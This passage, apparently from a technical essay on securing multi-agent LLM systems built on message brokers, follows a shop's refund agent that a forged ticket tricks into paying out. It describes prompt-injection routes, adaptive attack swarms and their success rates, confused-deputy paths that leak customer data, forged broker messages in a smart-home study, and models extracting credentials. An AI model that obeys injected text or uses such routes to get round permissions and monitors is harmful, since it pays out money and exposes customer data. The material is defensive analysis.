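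The shop can request a specific version of the model and repeat its tests before moving to the next. This restores something like a reviewed release, although the tests only sample the new behaviour and providers eventually withdraw old versions. People also change the other parts of an agent. Tallam (2026), in *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, lists updating agent configurations without reviewing permissions as one way that systems drift from their intended access rules without an attacker. If the shop gave the refund agent one more tool, every message on every topic it reads could lead to more kinds of action, but the broker's permissions would stay the same.

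### Ordinary software obeys data too

A software engineer could object that this contrast overstates how predictable ordinary programs are. The reviewer of the ten-line program has not read the payment library, the database or the Python interpreter. Attackers have used malicious data to take over many programs whose developers thought they knew what their code would do.

Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021, is a striking example. Log4j is a library that Java programs use to write log entries. One of its features replaced special expressions in the logged text with values, which it could fetch from another server. An attacker who got such an expression into a log entry could make the program fetch code from the attacker's server and run it. If the shop had written its refund program in Java, with one extra line that used Log4j to log the customer's reason, the program's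 possible actions would have included running any code an attacker chose. The feature had been in the library since 2013, and no one could have found the problem by reading only the shop's own code.

SQL injection is older and simpler. Programs use SQL to send commands to databases. Suppose a program looks up an order by adding whatever the customer typed to the end of a command that selects orders by number. If a customer types `1042 OR 1=1`, the command's condition becomes true for every order, so the database returns them all.

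Programs and agents therefore differ in degree in how fully a reviewer can inspect them. The reviewer's list always depended on libraries that someone else had checked, or that nobody had. They differ more fundamentally in how people can repair them. Log4Shell was in a specific feature, which the maintainers first disabled and then removed. After that, no log message could trigger it, whatever its wording. An agent has no equivalent code to delete, because its purpose is to act on the meaning of text. Developers can train a model to resist known attacks, and this works well, but it doesn't establish how the model will respond to a new one.

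SQL injection has an even neater remedy, the parameterised query. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the customer's text separately as the value to fill it. The database never interprets that value as part of the command. If the customer enters "1042 OR 1=1", the database looks for an order with that number and finds none. This works for any value, so nobody has to recognise attacks.

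Current language models have no such mechanism. Markers in the context show which parts come from the operator, the user or a tool, but according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026), nothing in the model's architecture enforces the distinction. Developers train models to give the marked parts different weight, but persistent attackers have repeatedly got around this training. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* conjectures that they will always be able to. The conjecture is extrapolated from past failures, not proven, and the paper lists provable separation of instructions from data as an open research problem.

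Complete separation of instructions and data might not be desirable anyway. Agents are useful partly because they can follow instructions they find along the way, such as a web page explaining how to use a service, whereas a value in a database query should never be run as a command. Separation also would not have stopped the false refund, since an agent that treated the ticket purely as data could still believe the lie about the supervisor. Tallam's broader point about the comparison with SQL injection is that even if nothing could trick an agent, someone would still have to decide which data each agent may read and what it may do on another's behalf.

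The nearest working equivalents restrict what happens after a model has read untrusted text. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes the dual-LLM pattern, in which one model reads the untrusted text but has no tools, while another calls the tools without seeing the text. Information-flow labels, tags that follow data and record how far to trust it, allow finer distinctions. The shop could use a simpler version, in which a model reads each complaint and produces only an order number and one of the words "damaged", "late" or "missing" for the ten-line program to process. Hostile text could still produce a false claim for an order, but nothing outside the program's list. The shop would lose the agent's judgement about unusual cases.

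### People are not fixed subscribers either

Companies have always sent messages to recipients whose behaviour nobody can predict by reading code. A clerk, like an agent, might believe the note about the supervisor. If businesses can tolerate this unpredictability in clerks, perhaps they can tolerate it in agents.

But businesses limit how much a clerk can pay out, require a second signature above a certain sum, keep records and hold people responsible. These controls don't depend on knowing how a clerk would respond to every possible letter, and they still work when someone deceives the clerk. The comparison therefore supports using agents with similar limits, such as a check outside the model on each tool call. It doesn't support the idea that controlling incoming messages is enough.

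Agents also differ from clerks in ways that help an attacker. Unlike a clerk, an agent can be copied exactly, so an attacker can rehearse on the copy, as GPT-Red did with the vending machine. An attacker who fools one clerk has to start again with the next, but every copy of an agent runs the same model, so the same words may fool the others too. Weaknesses can also carry over between models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 test scenarios and on models from several companies.

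People are not a dependable safeguard for agents either. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats human error as a separate design problem, because users approve requests they do not understand and administrators grant too much access. A shop that sent every refund to a clerk for approval would still need to consider what the clerk sees. If the screen shows only "refund $180, approved by supervisor", the clerk has no more information than the agent had.

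### What current models resist

The most serious objection is that models have become much better at ignoring injected instructions. If they never obeyed a hostile message, it would matter less that nobody can tell how they will behave by reading code.

AgentDojo, the benchmark from the LogAct experiment, shows that models have become much better at resisting attacks. It places an agent in a simulated workplace, gives it harmless tasks and hides an attacker's instructions in the data that its tools return. Almost half of the attacks succeeded against the older model in that experiment when it was unprotected. Zhou and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5 and GPT 5.4 on the part of AgentDojo that simulates the chat program Slack. This part pairs each of 21 user tasks with each of 5 attacks, making 105 combinations. All four models resisted the attack in every combination,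 even without any rules enforced outside the model.

Zhou and colleagues did not conclude that outside rules were unnecessary. To simulate an attack that had already fooled the model, they altered their system so that a model reading hostile data received only that data as its task. They ran each model 735 times. Without outside rules, the attacker achieved the goal in 16% of runs with GPT 5.4 and 42% with Opus 4.7. With the rules in force, the attacker never succeeded, but the number of user tasks that Opus 4.7 completed fell from 523 to 351. In the earlier test, then, all the protection had come from the models' own resistance.

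AgentDojo's attacks are also fixed texts, while a real attacker can change the wording after each failure. Kurakin and colleagues recount that in 2025, attackers who adapted this way raised the success rate against twelve published defences from nearly zero to over 90%. The researchers' own attack, from November 2026, uses sixteen agents that share notes and a ranking of the best texts so far. Each scenario pairs a user's request with an unrelated tool call that the agents try to provoke. In one, a student's assistant books a tutoring session, and the agents try to make it record a particular blood pressure and heart rate. An attack counts as successful only if the tool's name and arguments match the target call almost exactly.

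Results for the same model vary enormously with the attacker, the setting and the number of attempts:

| Model | Attack | Success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | people, in OpenAI's copy of the competition scenarios | 13% of scenarios |
| GPT-5.1 | GPT-Red, same scenarios | 84% of scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | swarm using Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 attempts | 0% of scenarios |
| Gemini 4 Argon | swarm using Gemini 4 Argon, 150 attempts | 13% of scenarios |
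| Gemini 4 Argon | swarm using Gemini 4 Argon, up to 320 attempts | 34% of scenarios |

Testing Gemini 4 Argon against only the weaker swarm would have shown perfect resistance. The stronger attacker was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. The false ticket is similar in that it presents the approval as a routine part of a refund request.

Kurakin and colleagues turned off the defences that Google normally runs around its models, and the harmless actions they tried to provoke may be easier to trigger than obviously damaging ones. The attackers could also see how the target responded, which a customer of the shop mostly could not. The results therefore don't predict how deployed products would fare. They are more worrying for agents that run on open models, as in the simulated factory. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still resisted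 in 1% to 5% of scenarios after 150 attempts.

The setting in which an agent runs matters as much as the attacker. According to VentureBeat, when Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, none of 200 attacks succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time. By the 200th attempt, the success rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

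### Why a rate is not a bound

A bound, such as the ten-line program's limit of one refund per order, covers every possible message, while a success rate covers only the messages someone tried. Even if the 105 attacks were a random sample, zero successes would be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true success rate of nearly 3%. And attackers look for messages that work rather than choosing them at random from a benchmark.

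Even a small success rate gives an attacker a good chance of succeeding at least once over many attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol fails on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. This is an excellent result, although GPT-Red's texts were used in the model's training. At that rate, the chance of at least one success would be about 10% after 200 attempts, 50% after 1,386 and over 99% after 10,000. The shop's form is public and free to use, so an attacker can try repeatedly.

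Real attempts are not independent, so the formula gives only a rough idea. Sometimes it overestimates the attacker's chances. From Opus 4.6's 17.8% success rate for a single attempt, it would predict success in 86% of cases after ten attempts, whereas Anthropic measured 78.6% after 200, presumably because some situations are much harder to attack than others. It can also underestimate them, since an attacker who finds a text that works can send it again. In the competition, Dziemian and colleagues recorded 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, with rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For every model, successes kept rising roughly in line with attempts, so the participants showed no sign of running out of attacks.

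Low attack success rates are still valuable. They make attacks slower and more expensive and, when combined with a limit outside the model, reduce the remaining harm. Suppose the shop receives 10,000 hostile tickets and 0.05% of them succeed. With one payment per ticket and the $200 cap, the expected loss is at most $1,000, which the shop could treat as a cost of doing business. If an attacker found a text that worked reliably and sent it all day, the loss would depend on whether the payment tool also had a daily limit. Another customer's address is different, because one successful attack is enough to disclose it.

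## Topic permissions and what an agent may read

The surest way to keep an agent from disclosing an address is never to deliver the address to it. A broker can withhold messages through topic permissions, also called access control list entries. The refund agent can see every customer's address only because someone allowed it to subscribe to `shop/orders/#`. Without that permission, the broker would not deliver orders to the agent, whatever instructions a ticket contained.

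Topic permissions limit only what the broker delivers to an agent. Other agents may pass on what they have read, so an organization that wants to know what its agents could disclose also has to work out the indirect routes by which information can reach each one.

### How brokers came to control access

A publisher may want only certain subscribers to receive its messages, as a stock-quote service does when it charges for quotes, and it may want to hide their content from the broker. Subscribers may want to hide their interests, since a company that subscribes to the CVs of battery chemists reveals something about its plans. Both are hard to hide from a broker that matches messages by content, because it needs both to find a match. A broker that matches topic names can at least forward encrypted payloads. Topic permissions control only who may receive which messages.

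Early research on publish-subscribe systems concentrated on speed and scale. In *Role-Based Access Control for Publish/Subscribe Middleware Architectures*, Belokosztolszki, Eyers and colleagues wrote that the field had largely neglected access control, and presented what they believed to be the first complete architecture for it. In their design, administrators attach permissions to roles, such as "paid-up subscriber", and don't have to edit those permissions when customers enter or leave a role.

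In this design, every type of message has an owner, who decides which roles may send or receive it. The owner need not publish anything. To subscribe, a client sends its request and credentials to its broker, which evaluates the owner's policy and then accepts the request, refuses it, or accepts a narrower version. For example, a client that asks for all tennis results might get only matches between players in the top 50. The broker evaluates the full policy only when a client subscribes or announces that it will publish. After that, it only compares each message with the stored restriction, which reduces processing because messages far outnumber subscriptions.

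By default, the broker does not notify clients when it narrows their subscriptions. An ordinary program receives fewer messages, but an agent may draw conclusions from what is missing. If the refund agent asked for all orders and received only this month's without being told, it might tell a customer with an older order that the order doesn't exist. If the broker openly refused the request instead, the surrounding software could add an explanation of the limit to the agent's context.

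In *Access Control in Publish/Subscribe Systems* (2008), Bacon, Eyers and colleagues developed this approach for networks shared by several organisations, such as hospitals and police forces. A policy sets which roles may define a message type, advertise an intention to publish it, publish it, or subscribe to it. Their stated main focus was confidentiality, but they also wanted to prevent flooding. Publishers need permission to advertise and to publish, so any spammer would have to be an authenticated member of some role, whom the organisation could hold accountable. Neither concern covers an authorised publisher whose message persuades a subscriber to do something it shouldn't.

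Permissions in this design can apply to parts of a message. An owner can let a role read some fields and not others, and the brokers can encrypt each field under a separate key. A permission can also fix a value. If it says that a field must equal 500, the broker sets the field to 500 in whatever the client publishes. Bacon and colleagues were also working on brokers that alter data in transit, for instance by replacing exact values with ranges. (The design distributes permissions as signed certificates that one organisation can delegate to another, a form of capability-based access.)

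Field-level control would suit the shop well. The refund agent needs an order's price and delivery status but has little need for the street address. If the broker removed the address before delivering the message, the agent could not disclose it, even if it tried to follow a persuasive request in a ticket.

### Permissions in MQTT and Kafka

The MQTT standard leaves permission rules to each broker, and brokers commonly let administrators grant reading and writing separately. Kafka does too, and its rules can apply to a single topic or to every topic whose name starts with a given prefix.

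The default settings are easy to misjudge. Kafka checks no topic permissions until an administrator switches on a component called an authorizer. After that, only designated superusers can access a topic that no rule mentions, unless another setting reverses this. Since version 2.0, Mosquitto, a widely used open-source MQTT broker, has by default accepted connections only from its own machine. Once an administrator opens it to other machines, it requires a login, but every client that logs in can read and write every topic unless the administrator also supplies an access list. Without that list, giving each agent its own password does not limit which topics it can read or write.

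*Securing Agent Access to the UNS Guardrails for Autonomous Actions*, Manditereza's guide from the broker company HiveMQ, recommends treating reading and writing as different categories of risk for agents in factories, because reading a temperature gives an agent information, while writing an oven's target temperature changes the physical world. The guide sketches roles based on this distinction. An energy optimiser may read power meters and the status of the heating and ventilation, and may publish new heating and ventilation settings. A maintenance agent in the "reader" role may read vibration and temperature data but may not publish anything.

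What an agent reads can change what it does, so permission to read a topic gives everyone who writes to that topic a chance to influence how the agent uses any of its tools. Even reference data such as a shop's order records can include delivery notes written by customers. A vibration reading from a sensor leaves much less room for such influence than a free-text delivery note, so the risk depends on who can write to the topic and what form their messages take.

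Manditereza advises never giving an agent a subscription that ends in the number sign, and using the plus sign sparingly. One reason is that a wildcard permission automatically covers matching topics added later. Suppose the shop's fraud team starts publishing its suspicions under `shop/orders/1042/fraud-notes`. The refund agent, which may read `shop/orders/#`, receives them at once and might reveal them when replying to an angry customer's ticket.

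A narrower permission such as `shop/orders/+/status` would exclude the fraud notes and addresses, but it would still cover all 500 of the shop's orders because the plus sign matches any order. The order system would also have to publish status and address under separate topics, since an MQTT broker doesn't look inside payloads. Bacon and colleagues considered the same workaround, publishing a separate version of each message for each access level, and noted that it becomes hard to manage with many fields or levels.

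The broker must also compare wildcards correctly. If an agent with permission for `shop/orders/+/status` asks to subscribe to `shop/orders/#`, the request covers more topics than the permission does. The broker can refuse the request, or accept it and drop every message that the agent may not read. Both are safe if the broker works out which topics a filter could match. Administrators must also write wildcards correctly. Some sample permissions in the HiveMQ guide, such as `site/+/area-+/+/vibration`, are not valid MQTT filters, because a plus sign must fill a whole level.

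### What a read permission guarantees for an agent

Suppose an attacker uses a ticket to take complete control of the refund agent and tells it to read the shop's payroll. The model can at most make its software send the broker a request to subscribe to `shop/payroll/#`. The broker looks up the agent's identity, compares the requested filter with the agent's permissions regardless of the ticket's wording, and refuses the request.

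If every delivery passes through the broker's check, an agent cannot directly read a topic for which it has no permission, no matter what text it has seen. The ten-line program had the same kind of bound, which attack success rates cannot provide. The guarantee holds without anyone testing how well the model resists manipulation, and updating the model cannot weaken it.

Security engineers call this condition complete mediation, and it is hard to meet. It fails if the refund agent has a database tool that can look up payroll records without going through the broker. It also fails if the agent can run commands on a machine where another program keeps its broker password, because the agent could then connect as that program and get its permissions. In the incidents that Anthropic investigated, models extracted credentials from systems they had entered. The guarantee also no longer holds if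 the agent can edit the access list, for example because someone gave it administrative tools for maintenance.

Even when the condition holds, the permission only controls access to the topic, so the information in it can still spread through other topics. Any component that may read payroll messages and publish elsewhere could copy a salary into a topic that the refund agent reads.

### Calculating worst-case reach

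An agent's worst-case reach is everything it could read or trigger, directly or through other agents, if every agent passed on or acted on anything it received. An operator can calculate it from the list of permissions and tools, without running a model.

The calculation treats the system as a network of arrows. Each subscription permission becomes an arrow from the topic to the component that may read it. Each publishing permission becomes an arrow from the component to the topic, and each tool gets an arrow from the agent that may call it. If a tool returns data, another arrow leads back to the agent. Write *x* ⇝ *y* if a chain of arrows leads from *x* to *y*. Then, for an agent *a*:

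- what *a* could learn is {*x* : *x* ⇝ *a*}, found by following the arrows backwards
- what *a* could set in motion is {*y* : *a* ⇝ *y*}, found by following them forwards

A computer can do this quickly even for a large system, since it needs to visit each arrow only once in each direction.

The earlier description of the shop's network left out the order system, which publishes each order with the customer's delivery note. For simplicity, we assume that the payment tool reports only whether a payment succeeded.

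```
customers -> web form -> shop/tickets/new -> triage agent
triage agent -> shop/refunds/requests -> refund agent
customers -> order system -> shop/orders/# -> refund agent
refund agent -> payment tool
refund agent -> shop/replies/out -> customers
```

Customers do not have permission to read `shop/orders/#`, but the refund agent does, and it may publish to `shop/replies/out`, which customers see. In the worst case, customers could therefore see every order in the shop. Similarly, the web form has no permission to request refunds and no access to the payment tool, but its text can reach the tool through the triage agent and then the refund agent. The false refund of $180 took this route.

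In both cases, the refund agent is a confused deputy, the security term for a component with legitimate authority that is led to use it for someone who lacks that authority. The agent needs to read orders to judge complaints, and it needs to answer customers, so auditors who checked each permission separately would approve them all.

The arrows also form a loop, because customers who receive replies can write new tickets. Even the triage agent could therefore receive another customer's address if someone who had obtained it pasted it into the form. This matters little here because the address would already have leaked, but in a larger system, loops can connect parts that the designers meant to keep separate.

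### Why reading the code shortens the list

The calculation assumes that every input to a component can affect every output. A component with *i* inputs and *o* outputs therefore has *i* × *o* internal connections. The refund agent reads two sets of topics and has two outputs, the payment tool and the replies topic, so it has four connections.

If the ten-line refund program did this job, a reviewer could rule out most of the information these connections might carry. The reader learns only that a refund went through, because the program's reply is fixed. The connections to the payment tool remain, but they carry only an order number and a valid reason from the request, and the price and buyer from the order record.

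In a system made of such programs, someone who reads the code can rule out most of the indirect routes. Access lists alone could therefore describe reasonably well who might learn or do what. With an agent, all four connections remain possible, whatever its system prompt says, because its code rules none of them out.

Worst-case reach is an upper limit and doesn't predict what will happen. Current models ignore most injected instructions, and an attack that has to work on two agents in a row may well be harder than an attack on one. A route in the calculation means only that the permissions don't block it, so the shop must rely on the models or some other control to stop an attack along that route.

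The limit can also be too loose to help. In the simulated factory, each module's agent can send messages to its neighbours. If these links run both ways and connect all six modules, every agent's reach includes every tool in the factory, and the calculation no longer distinguishes one agent from another. EdgeCitadel's monitoring program reads all the traffic, but it is fixed code that passes on only the commands people issue. If an agent replaced it, any message on the system could lead to any command.

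The broker's permissions also cover only part of the network. Agents may share files, send email or call tool servers directly, as in Solace Agent Mesh. A calculation that leaves out these channels underestimates the reach, so it is no longer a worst case.

### Removing one permission at a time

The operator can use the same calculation to compare changes before making them. For the shop, removing a single permission has these effects:

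| Permission removed | Can order data reach customers? | Can customers' text reach the payment tool? |
|---|---|---|
| none | yes | yes |
| triage agent may publish refund requests | yes | yes, in delivery notes |
| refund agent may read `shop/orders/#` | no | yes |
| refund agent may publish replies | no | yes |
| refund agent may call the payment tool | yes | no |

In the second row, cutting off the triage agent stops tickets but does not isolate the payment tool from the public. Customers also write delivery notes, which reach the refund agent with the order records. To close this route, the shop would have to remove the notes from the records or publish them under a topic that the refund agent may not read.

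Removing any single permission does not solve both problems, and each removal limits what the refund agent can do. The agent cannot check a complaint without order records. If it cannot reply, another component has to inform the customer, which may be acceptable if that component is a fixed program that sends a standard sentence.

Dividing the work among more agents does not necessarily keep order data from customers. Suppose the shop splits the refund agent into one that decides and one that writes to customers, and only the first may read orders. If the deciding agent sends the writing agent free text, that text can still carry order data to customers. The message cannot include an address if a fixed program between the agents accepts only the ticket's order number and the word "paid" or "refused".

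Manditereza describes a similar arrangement for dangerous commands. The agent may publish only to a topic for proposals, such as `oven/setpoint/proposed`. A separate approval service, with its own identity, checks each proposal and republishes acceptable ones to the topic that controls the oven. The network of arrows still has a path from the agent to the oven, but only through the approval service. If that service is a program that rejects any temperature above a limit, a reviewer can read the limit in its code, but if it is another agent, the worst-case reach is the same as before.

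The shop could also narrow a permission instead of removing it. Bacon and colleagues describe roles with parameters, such as a treating doctor for one particular patient. The broker can withdraw such a role as soon as a condition stops being true. The shop could allow the refund agent to read order 1042 only while it is handling a ticket about order 1042. One successful ticket would then expose at most one order, instead of the 500 the agent can read under the wildcard.

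This works only if something reliable chooses the order. If the software took the order number from the ticket, an attacker could type another customer's number. A fixed program would have to check that the order belongs to the customer's account, so the shop would need customers to log in before they complain. The agent must also start each ticket with an empty context, because a broker can end a subscription but cannot remove an address from text the model has already received.

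All these changes act on whole routes. Information-flow labels can be more selective. For example, they can block a reply that uses another customer's order while allowing one that uses the customer's own order.

### Brokers that match by meaning

Both the permissions and the arrows depend on topic names. Some newer designs for agents drop topic names and deliver each message to whichever agents it seems relevant to, so that agents from different makers need not agree on names in advance. An agent could ask for "complaints about damaged goods" and receive a message about a smashed vase.

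A publish-subscribe system can match messages to subscriptions by meaning using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes from texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. RAPS, the system from *Towards Adaptive, Scalable, and Robust Coordination of LLM Agents*, compares each message's embedding with those of the agents' subscriptions. It selects at most three agents whose subscriptions exceed a threshold of similarity to the message, then drops any with a poor reputation.

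*Neural Router* (Lovén, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to decide which subscriptions match each message. Subscribers describe their interests in ordinary sentences. In the simplest version, the software puts all the descriptions and a batch of messages into one prompt, and the model lists the matching subscriptions by number for each message. More elaborate versions first use embeddings to group similar subscriptions, so that each prompt contains fewer of them.

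Lovén and colleagues measured how often such matching goes wrong on public collections of texts that people had labelled by subject. They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of deliveries that were correct with the share of required deliveries that the system made. A perfect score is 1.

| Messages | Subscriptions | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude Sonnet 4 | Embeddings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
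| Tweets | 19 | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| EU laws | 201 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Smart-home sensor records | 19 | 0.40 | not reported | 0.23 |

The language models did much better than embeddings on the tweets, but Haiku did worse on the laws, where it had to choose among ten times as many subscriptions. The smallest open model tested scored almost zero on the laws.

On the tweets, Haiku missed about a third of the correct deliveries. It also made roughly one wrong delivery for every two messages, because an average tweet matched only 1.6 of the 19 subscriptions and Haiku sent it to 3% of the remaining 17 or so.

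The models in this experiment date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably do better. Some of the errors may also be debatable, since people can disagree about whether a tweet is about "sports" or "arts and culture". Lovén and colleagues put the cost at $0.023 per thousand tweets for Haiku, although their own token counts and prices work out to about $0.14. They intend the system for uses such as news feeds and dashboards, where a delay of a few seconds is acceptable.

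A wrong delivery that would waste a little of someone's time in a news feed discloses a customer's address when the message is an order record. Lovén and colleagues do not propose their router as a form of access control, but it becomes one in a system that has no other rule about who receives what. Access then depends on a learned policy, so a matching error can let an agent read a record it should not see.

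Such a filter is also less predictable than a name comparison because, as Lovén and colleagues note, the model may match the same message differently on two occasions. A new model version could change who receives what without anyone editing a permission. Some versions of the router also merge overlapping subscriptions to save space in the prompt, and every subscriber behind a merged description then receives whatever matches it. This is sensible when the subscribers merely have similar interests, but it would be a mistake if only one of them were entitled to the data.

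Publishers may also be able to manipulate the matching. The matching model's prompt includes the text of each message, so a customer could write a ticket that claims to be about payroll or instructs the model to select every subscription. Lovén and colleagues did not test such attacks. In one experiment, a small open model returned some subscription numbers that did not exist. Ordinary code can discard these, but it cannot detect when the model has chosen a real subscription that it should not have.

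In RAPS, messages can also affect later deliveries, because an agent rewrites its subscription in response to what it receives and the broker can then use the new version. A message about tax records could lead an agent to describe itself as a tax specialist and receive more such messages. This flexibility improved benchmark results, and the paper's reputation scores protect the quality of answers well. With three of five agents instructed to lie, the system answered 83% of general-knowledge questions correctly with reputation scores and 33% without them. But an agent earns its reputation by producing useful work, so a high score doesn't show that it is permitted to see a customer's address.

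If a broker uses only the meaning of messages to decide who receives them, no rule excludes any delivery. A diagram of possible message flows then needs an arrow from every publisher to every subscriber, and the worst-case reach includes everything on the broker.

A fixed permission check can restore the earlier guarantee. For a message *m*, let match(*m*) be the subscribers that the model selects and allowed(*m*) those that the access list permits. The broker delivers to

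recipients(*m*) = match(*m*) ∩ allowed(*m*),

that is, only to subscribers in both sets. Whatever the model selects, no one outside allowed(*m*) receives the message. The model can still fail to deliver a message to someone who needs it, or send it to a permitted agent that has no use for it.

The access check must use something fixed, such as a message's topic. If messages have no topics, the access list could use the publisher's identity and treat everything from the order system as order data. If a model instead classifies each message by its content, access again depends on a learned policy.

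*Federation of Agents* (Giusti, Werner and colleagues, 2025), a design from the physics laboratory CERN, comes close to this arrangement. Each agent publishes a profile with an embedding of its abilities, the resources it needs, and a list of permissions. A central agent divides a task into parts and scores each agent for each part by multiplying the similarity between the part and the agent's abilities by several other factors. One factor is 1 if the agent has all the required permissions and 0 otherwise, so an agent that lacks a required permission scores zero however well its abilities fit.

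The same design can skip the permission check at an earlier step. Before assigning any work, the central agent looks for agents that can suggest how to divide the task, and scores them in a similar way, with permissions included. But if no agent scores above the threshold, the published algorithm chooses the agents whose abilities best match the task, without checking permissions. It would then send those agents a task that no agent is permitted to see.

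Each agent also publishes its own permissions as part of its profile. Giusti and colleagues list it as an open problem that agents may misrepresent their abilities, and they propose verifiable credentials as future work. Until a trusted party sets the permissions, an agent could pass the check by claiming permissions it was never given.

Giusti and colleagues and the RAPS paper both measured the quality of the final answers but did not report how often messages went to the wrong agent. On a difficult set of medical conversations, the CERN system scored 0.13 out of 1, about thirteen times its best single agent's score, and took almost nine minutes per question on one workstation. A system can score well on such a test while making many unnecessary disclosures, because an agent that receives a message it shouldn't have seen may still contribute to a correct answer.

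A broker could also apply the access list before matching, so that the model chooses only among permitted subscribers. This might make the matching more accurate, since accuracy in the *Neural Router* experiments was much lower with 201 subscriptions than with 19. The broker would still need to check the model's output against the access list, in case it includes a subscriber that isn't permitted.

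## Knowing who sent a message

Topic permissions apply to identities, so they work only if the broker can identify the program on each connection. Receiving programs also need to identify the sender of each message, and they cannot do so from the topic alone if several programs may publish to it.

People might call the request "refund $180, approved by supervisor" an "authorised" message, but that word runs together four claims:

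| Claim | In the refund request | What could establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the sender is who it says | the triage agent sent this | a signature, or a sender field that the broker checks |
| Access: the sender may publish here | the triage agent may publish refund requests | the broker's topic permissions |
| Authority: the sender may ask for this action | the triage agent may ask for a refund of $180 | a rule about who may request what |
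| Truth: what the message says is true | a supervisor approved the refund | a record that the sender cannot write |

Identity, access and authority all hold for the false request. Only the approval is untrue.

Brokers handle part of this list. RabbitMQ is another widely used broker, and its *Authentication, Authorisation, Access Control* separates authentication, which establishes a user's identity, from authorisation, which determines what that user may do. But a broker has no built-in permission for refunds, so the shop has to write its own rule about who may request one. Some designs attach that authority to the message as a token stating which actions its holder may perform.

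Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1990), in *A Logic of Authentication*, set out the steps by which a receiver may get from a signed message to a belief in its content. Applied to the refund agent, they are:

1. The agent sees a statement signed with the triage agent's key, so it may conclude that the triage agent once said it.
2. If the statement is also fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current exchange, the agent may conclude that the triage agent believes it now.
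3. If the triage agent is also an authority on the subject, the agent may conclude that the statement is true.

The triage agent is an authority on what a ticket contains, but not on what supervisors have approved. The refund agent should therefore conclude only that "the triage agent believes that a supervisor approved this". Even that may be too strong, because the logic assumes that senders believe what they send, and Burrows and colleagues left untrustworthy senders out of their analysis. A language model can pass on a statement from a ticket without any basis for believing it.

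### Logins, signatures and nonces

A client usually proves its identity to an MQTT broker with a password or a certificate when it connects. MQTT has no field for the broker to tell subscribers who published a message, so a sender's name in the payload is whatever the publisher chose to write. Solace's *5 Security (non-normative)*, an annotated copy of the MQTT standard's security chapter, describes each client as having a "transitive trust relationship" with all others that may publish on the same topics. Under the MQTT rules of oneM2M, a standards body for connected devices, clients never authenticate one another directly and trust the broker to do it.

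oneM2M's rules also put the sender's identity in the topic name, which the shop could copy. If only the triage agent may publish to `shop/refunds/requests/triage`, the topic identifies the sender of everything that arrives there. This turns an ordinary topic permission into evidence of identity.

Other brokers have a sender field. According to RabbitMQ's *Validated User-ID*, the broker compares this field with the publisher's login name and rejects the message if they differ. But the broker checks nothing if the publisher leaves the field empty, so a receiver that relies on the field must refuse messages without it. Administrators can also mark a user as an "impersonator", who may fill in any name. When one RabbitMQ broker forwards messages to another, the receiving broker clears the field by default because it has no way to check whether the first broker is trustworthy.

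Both methods depend on a trustworthy broker. If the shop rents its broker from another company, that company's software decrypts each message on arrival and could change it. *MIRROR* (2026), a study of such intermediaries, notes that signatures between sender and receiver would solve this but would require creating, storing and replacing secret keys for every agent.

To sign a message, the sender's software uses a secret key to compute a short value, the signature, from the message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message, and changing a single character makes the check fail. A valid signature shows that someone with the secret key signed exactly this text. The signature stays with the message through queues and logs, whereas an encrypted connection protects the message only on its way to the next machine. The signature should also cover the topic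 and the intended receiver, because otherwise an attacker could copy a signed request to a topic where it means something else.

Ordinary software should hold the signing key where the model cannot read it. An agent that can read its own key can be persuaded to reveal it, and anyone who obtains the key can sign any message as that agent. In an experiment reported in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines* (Safin, Zisad and colleagues, 2026), signed tokens alone gave no protection against an attacker who had the key.

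A signature remains valid when someone sends the same message again. To prevent such replays, the sender includes a nonce, a value used only once, and the receiver rejects any nonce it has already seen. Senders usually add a timestamp too, so that the receiver can reject old messages and doesn't have to store nonces forever. Rejecting old messages conflicts with time decoupling. If the refund agent accepts only requests from the last five minutes and goes down overnight, it will reject nearly every request that waited in the queue. A two-day limit would let it accept those requests, but it would then have to store two days of nonces.

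If the shop runs several copies of the refund agent, they need a shared list of nonces that survives restarts, or an attacker could replay a request to a copy that had not seen it. If a customer submits the same complaint twice, the triage agent may publish two requests with different nonces, and both will be valid because a nonce identifies a message, not a refund. To prevent the second payment, the shop needs a rule that each order gets only one refund.

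### Forged messages in a smart home

The home-automation system that Zhan and colleagues studied lacked these protections. Each message included its sender's name, a type, a time and an identifier linking it to related messages, all written by the sender. The researchers examined 100 commands that the agents had sent while cooperating normally, covering five kinds of action, and found this information complete in every one. The log therefore appeared to be a perfect record of who had ordered what.

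The researchers then acted as a hostile client with access to the broker. They sent a command without a sender, a command under another agent's name, a copy of an earlier command, and a message published directly to a safety-critical topic. The broker accepted all four. A message published directly to an agent's inbox also bypassed the topic that mirrors traffic to a chat app, where a person was supposed to follow the traffic.

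In 150 trials of switching lights, the home's control software confirmed the change an average of 117 milliseconds after an agent published the command, and in less than about 152 milliseconds in 95% of trials. A door lock needs about half a second to move, so Zhan and colleagues think that a monitoring program could still stop a forged "unlock" command, though a person could not react in time.

This was a test of a default set-up, in one home with three agents. The broker was reachable only through a private network, but any client that got in could publish anything. Zhan and colleagues name the standard remedies without testing them. What each would do follows from how it works:

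| Message the broker accepted | Topic permissions | Signatures and nonces |
|---|---|---|
| No sender | stop clients that may not publish to the topic | the receiver rejects it as unsigned |
| False sender | stop it if each sender has its own topic | the receiver rejects it, since the signature does not fit |
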